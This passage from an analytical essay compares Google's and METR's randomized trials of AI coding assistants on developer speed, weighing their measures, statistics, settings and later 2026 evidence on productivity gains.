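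The meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues comes closest to a rebuttal. They write that the broader evidence counters the notion that current AI tools are ineffective in practice, and they cite METR's paper for that notion. But in METR's paper, Becker and colleagues say they have not shown that AI fails to speed up many or most developers. When Maier and colleagues cite the Google paper by itself, they are warning companies against generalizing from experiments to everyday production work.

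The argument is still worth testing because anyone who sees the two headline numbers together may think of it. It works only if both trials measured the same thing, Google's estimate at least has the correct sign, and the settings are similar enough for one result to be evidence about the other.

### Did they measure the same thing?

The Google trial largely does count against METR's finding, because both teams estimated the percentage change in the time needed for tasks defined before random assignment. Studies in this field rarely use such similar measures. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 different measures of productivity or related concepts, and a single study typically uses about five of them.

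Google measured time from logs and stopped before code review, whereas METR's developers reported their own times and included any work after review. Neither difference explains the 40-percentage-point gap between the two trials' estimates. On METR's tasks with usable screen recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the length of the recordings and 24% based on the developers' reports. Work after review averaged 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference of about 5% of a two-hour task.

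A more serious concern is that METR's developers could do more than a task required. With AI, they wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Some of the extra time might have gone into extra features or tests. But developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, when we would expect them to be slowed down more if this were the explanation.

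### Is Google's estimate right about the direction?

The Google trial probably counts against METR's finding, but its confidence interval extends to developers taking 3% more time with AI, and there is some added doubt because Google was evaluating its own tools. METR's estimate is only somewhat firmer, since its interval narrowly excludes no effect.

Even if all three premises held, the Google trial would not overturn METR's result, because METR's estimate is more precise. Its standard error on the log scale is about 0.08, compared with 0.14 for Google's. If both trials had measured the same effect, the best combined estimate would give METR's result about three times as much weight as Google's. That estimate works out to 8% more time with AI, with an interval from 6% less to 23% more. METR's claim of a slowdown would be much weaker, but the data would not support a saving of 21% either.

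A single common effect is unlikely, however. The two confidence intervals overlap only between 2% and 3% more time. A direct comparison of the estimates is a better test:

- Google's estimate on the log scale is −0.24, with a standard error of 0.14.
- METR's estimate is log(1.19) = 0.17. Its interval implies a standard error of (log 1.39 − log 1.02) / 3.92 = 0.08.
- The difference is 0.41, and its standard error is √(0.14² + 0.08²) = 0.16.

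The estimates are therefore about 2.6 standard errors apart. If the true effects were equal, chance would produce a gap this large in about one in a hundred pairs of trials.

That figure somewhat overstates the case against chance. METR's standard error assumes the 246 tasks are independent, though they came from only 16 people. If AI helps some developers and slows others, the uncertainty about developers in general is larger. But even doubling METR's standard error would leave the two estimates about two standard errors apart. People also compare these trials because they disagree, which makes chance look less plausible than it is. Still, chance alone is a poor explanation, and the differences between the settings offer better ones.

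### Are the settings similar enough?

This is the weakest premise, because the trials differed in almost everything except what they measured.

| | Google trial | METR trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 96 Google engineers | 16 open-source developers |
| Work | One set task for a fake product | 246 real tasks from the developers' own projects |
| Experience with the code | None | Five years on average |
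| Existing code | Ten files with 474 lines, tied to Google's internal systems | About 1.1 million lines on average |
| AI tools | Three suggestion features, model undisclosed | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet |
| Use of AI | Instructed to use the features | Free to use any tool or none |
| Change in time with AI | 21% less | 19% more |

Becker and colleagues draw a similar contrast in a table comparing their trial with six earlier studies. They credit Google with fixing its outcome measure in advance, but mark its task as synthetic and its engineers as lacking high familiarity with the code. They put a question mark in the column for AI at least as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, because Google did not name its model. These judgments are fair, but the mark against the engineers is easy to misread because the column combines experience with familiarity, and the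 engineers lacked only familiarity.

Becker and colleagues also describe the Google task as "more greenfield" than their own, meaning closer to starting from scratch, without existing code. The comparison is right, because Google's engineers were building a new service and had no old users or years of accumulated exceptions to worry about. But the description understates the task's constraints, since the work also depended on existing files and Google's internal standards. It falls somewhere between Peng's toy web server and the mature projects in METR's trial.

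### Why AI might help in one setting and not the other

Familiarity with the code is a leading candidate for explaining the trials' different results. For about half the tasks, METR's developers rated in advance how much experience they had with that type of work. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they considered themselves close to expert, and on tasks they could complete from memory. Becker and colleagues call this evidence moderate. One developer who was new to Git hooks, scripts that run automatically at certain points when a programmer saves or shares code, estimated that AI had saved three hours. Another saw "no way agent mode can do better than me" at maintaining a specialized part of a project.

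Goedecke finds familiarity with the code the most convincing of METR's explanations and wanted to see the trial repeated on unfamiliar code. Google had run a similar experiment a year earlier with simpler tools, and its engineers were probably faster with AI. That result fits the explanation, but the two trials differed in too many other ways for it to be a proper test. Some of the help METR's developers described also came from asking AI questions or having it find things, which Google's three features were not built for.

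The type of task may matter as much. Google's engineers had specific instructions and finished when the tests passed, whereas METR's developers had to satisfy reviewers with high standards, many of them unwritten. One developer explained that a particular line had to stay for compatibility with older data, but the model lacked that information. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. Goedecke adds that almost all of the public projects were libraries or compilers, which need better code than a startup's prototype.

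Other evidence points to larger gains on set tasks. Borg and colleagues asked participants to add a feature to a Java web application, and the median completion time was 30.7% lower for those who used AI. The researchers treat this part of their experiment as observational, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap.

The tools are a less obvious explanation, because METR's developers had the more capable ones. If capability were all that mattered, they should have gained more than Google's engineers. But tools that attempt larger changes can also waste more time. A programmer can ignore a suggested line of code with almost no effort, while giving an agent a larger change means writing instructions, waiting and checking the result. In the recordings of tasks with AI, METR's developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting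 for it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result.

Practice with the tools might also explain part of the difference. Google's engineers worked in their usual editor with features already available to them, while only 44% of METR's developers had used Cursor before. Yet METR's developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours was faster with AI, but one person is too few to establish a pattern.

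METR's result is more puzzling because its developers could choose when to use AI. Google told its AI group to use the features, whereas METR's developers could have stopped if AI was slowing them down. Becker and colleagues suggest that they kept using it because they believed it was helping, in which case being free to stop would not have protected them. Some may also have accepted slower work because it was easier, and several said that taking part in the trial had led them to overuse AI. Newman points out that those who reported using AI as normal were slowed down less, but still not sped up.

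Comparing the two trials cannot separate these explanations, because the trials differed in all the conditions. An experiment could do so by having the same developers use the same tools on both familiar and unfamiliar code.

### Feeling faster and being faster

The METR finding most likely to apply in other settings may be that developers misjudged how AI affected their speed. The Google trial does not show whether its engineers made the same mistake, because Paradis and colleagues do not report how much time the engineers thought AI had saved them.

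Google's measurement of 21% does not show that METR's developers were right to believe AI had saved them 20%. The match is a coincidence, because the developers were estimating the effect on their own tasks, which took longer with AI, while Google measured other people doing a different task. Google's interval is also so wide that almost any optimistic guess would seem to fit. It includes the developers' earlier forecast of 24%, as well as the 38% and 39% that experts in machine learning and economics predicted for METR's trial.

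Goedecke suggests that AI makes work feel faster because it takes less mental effort and leaves time for other things. That would help explain why 69% of METR's developers kept using Cursor after the trial. It is also a reason to be careful with surveys like the one O'Reilly describes, in which Anthropic's employees reported a 50% productivity boost in late 2025. The gain may be real, especially with newer tools, but a survey alone can't prove it.

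### Evidence from 2026

The meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues supports the view that results depend on the setting. Across 14 studies of productivity, they found a moderate average benefit from AI of 0.33 standard deviations (95% interval 0.09 to 0.58). The average was 0.73 in laboratory experiments, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and only the laboratory average differed significantly from zero. METR's slowdown therefore comes from a setting where studies as a group have found little benefit, though most of the other open-source studies counted code submissions instead of measuring time.

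Maier and colleagues class Google's trial as a company study, but Paradis and colleagues call it a lab study, and a set task in a scheduled session is closer to a laboratory experiment than to ordinary work. Reclassifying it would probably not change the pattern. The difference in raw minutes is about 0.30 standard deviations, between the company and laboratory averages, so moving the trial to the laboratory group would tend to lower both averages.

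The Google and METR trials found effects in opposite directions, but they have the best risk-of-bias ratings of the randomized trials, so it is hard to dismiss either as merely the sloppier study. Maier and colleagues also found a smaller average effect in studies with a lower risk of bias, 0.08 compared with 0.50 in the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089).

METR tried to update its result with a second experiment, which it began in August 2025. In it, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The raw estimates now leaned toward AI saving time. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, and the new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

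METR considers these data unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore left out many of the people and tasks that stood to gain most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

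Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, therefore warns against quoting the update as proof of an 18% boost. The figure is also weak support for Google's 21%, since it comes from a handful of developers using much newer tools. TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help substantially. That pattern supports METR's concern about the missing tasks.

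Gains may have grown much larger since then. Kwa (2026), writing for METR in July, argued that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumed that the company's code was as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with the argument. If the conclusion is roughly right, neither the Google trial nor METR's first trial is much evidence of what current tools can do.

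METR is now considering other designs for its experiments, including giving developers a fixed task to complete with or without AI, as Google did in 2024.
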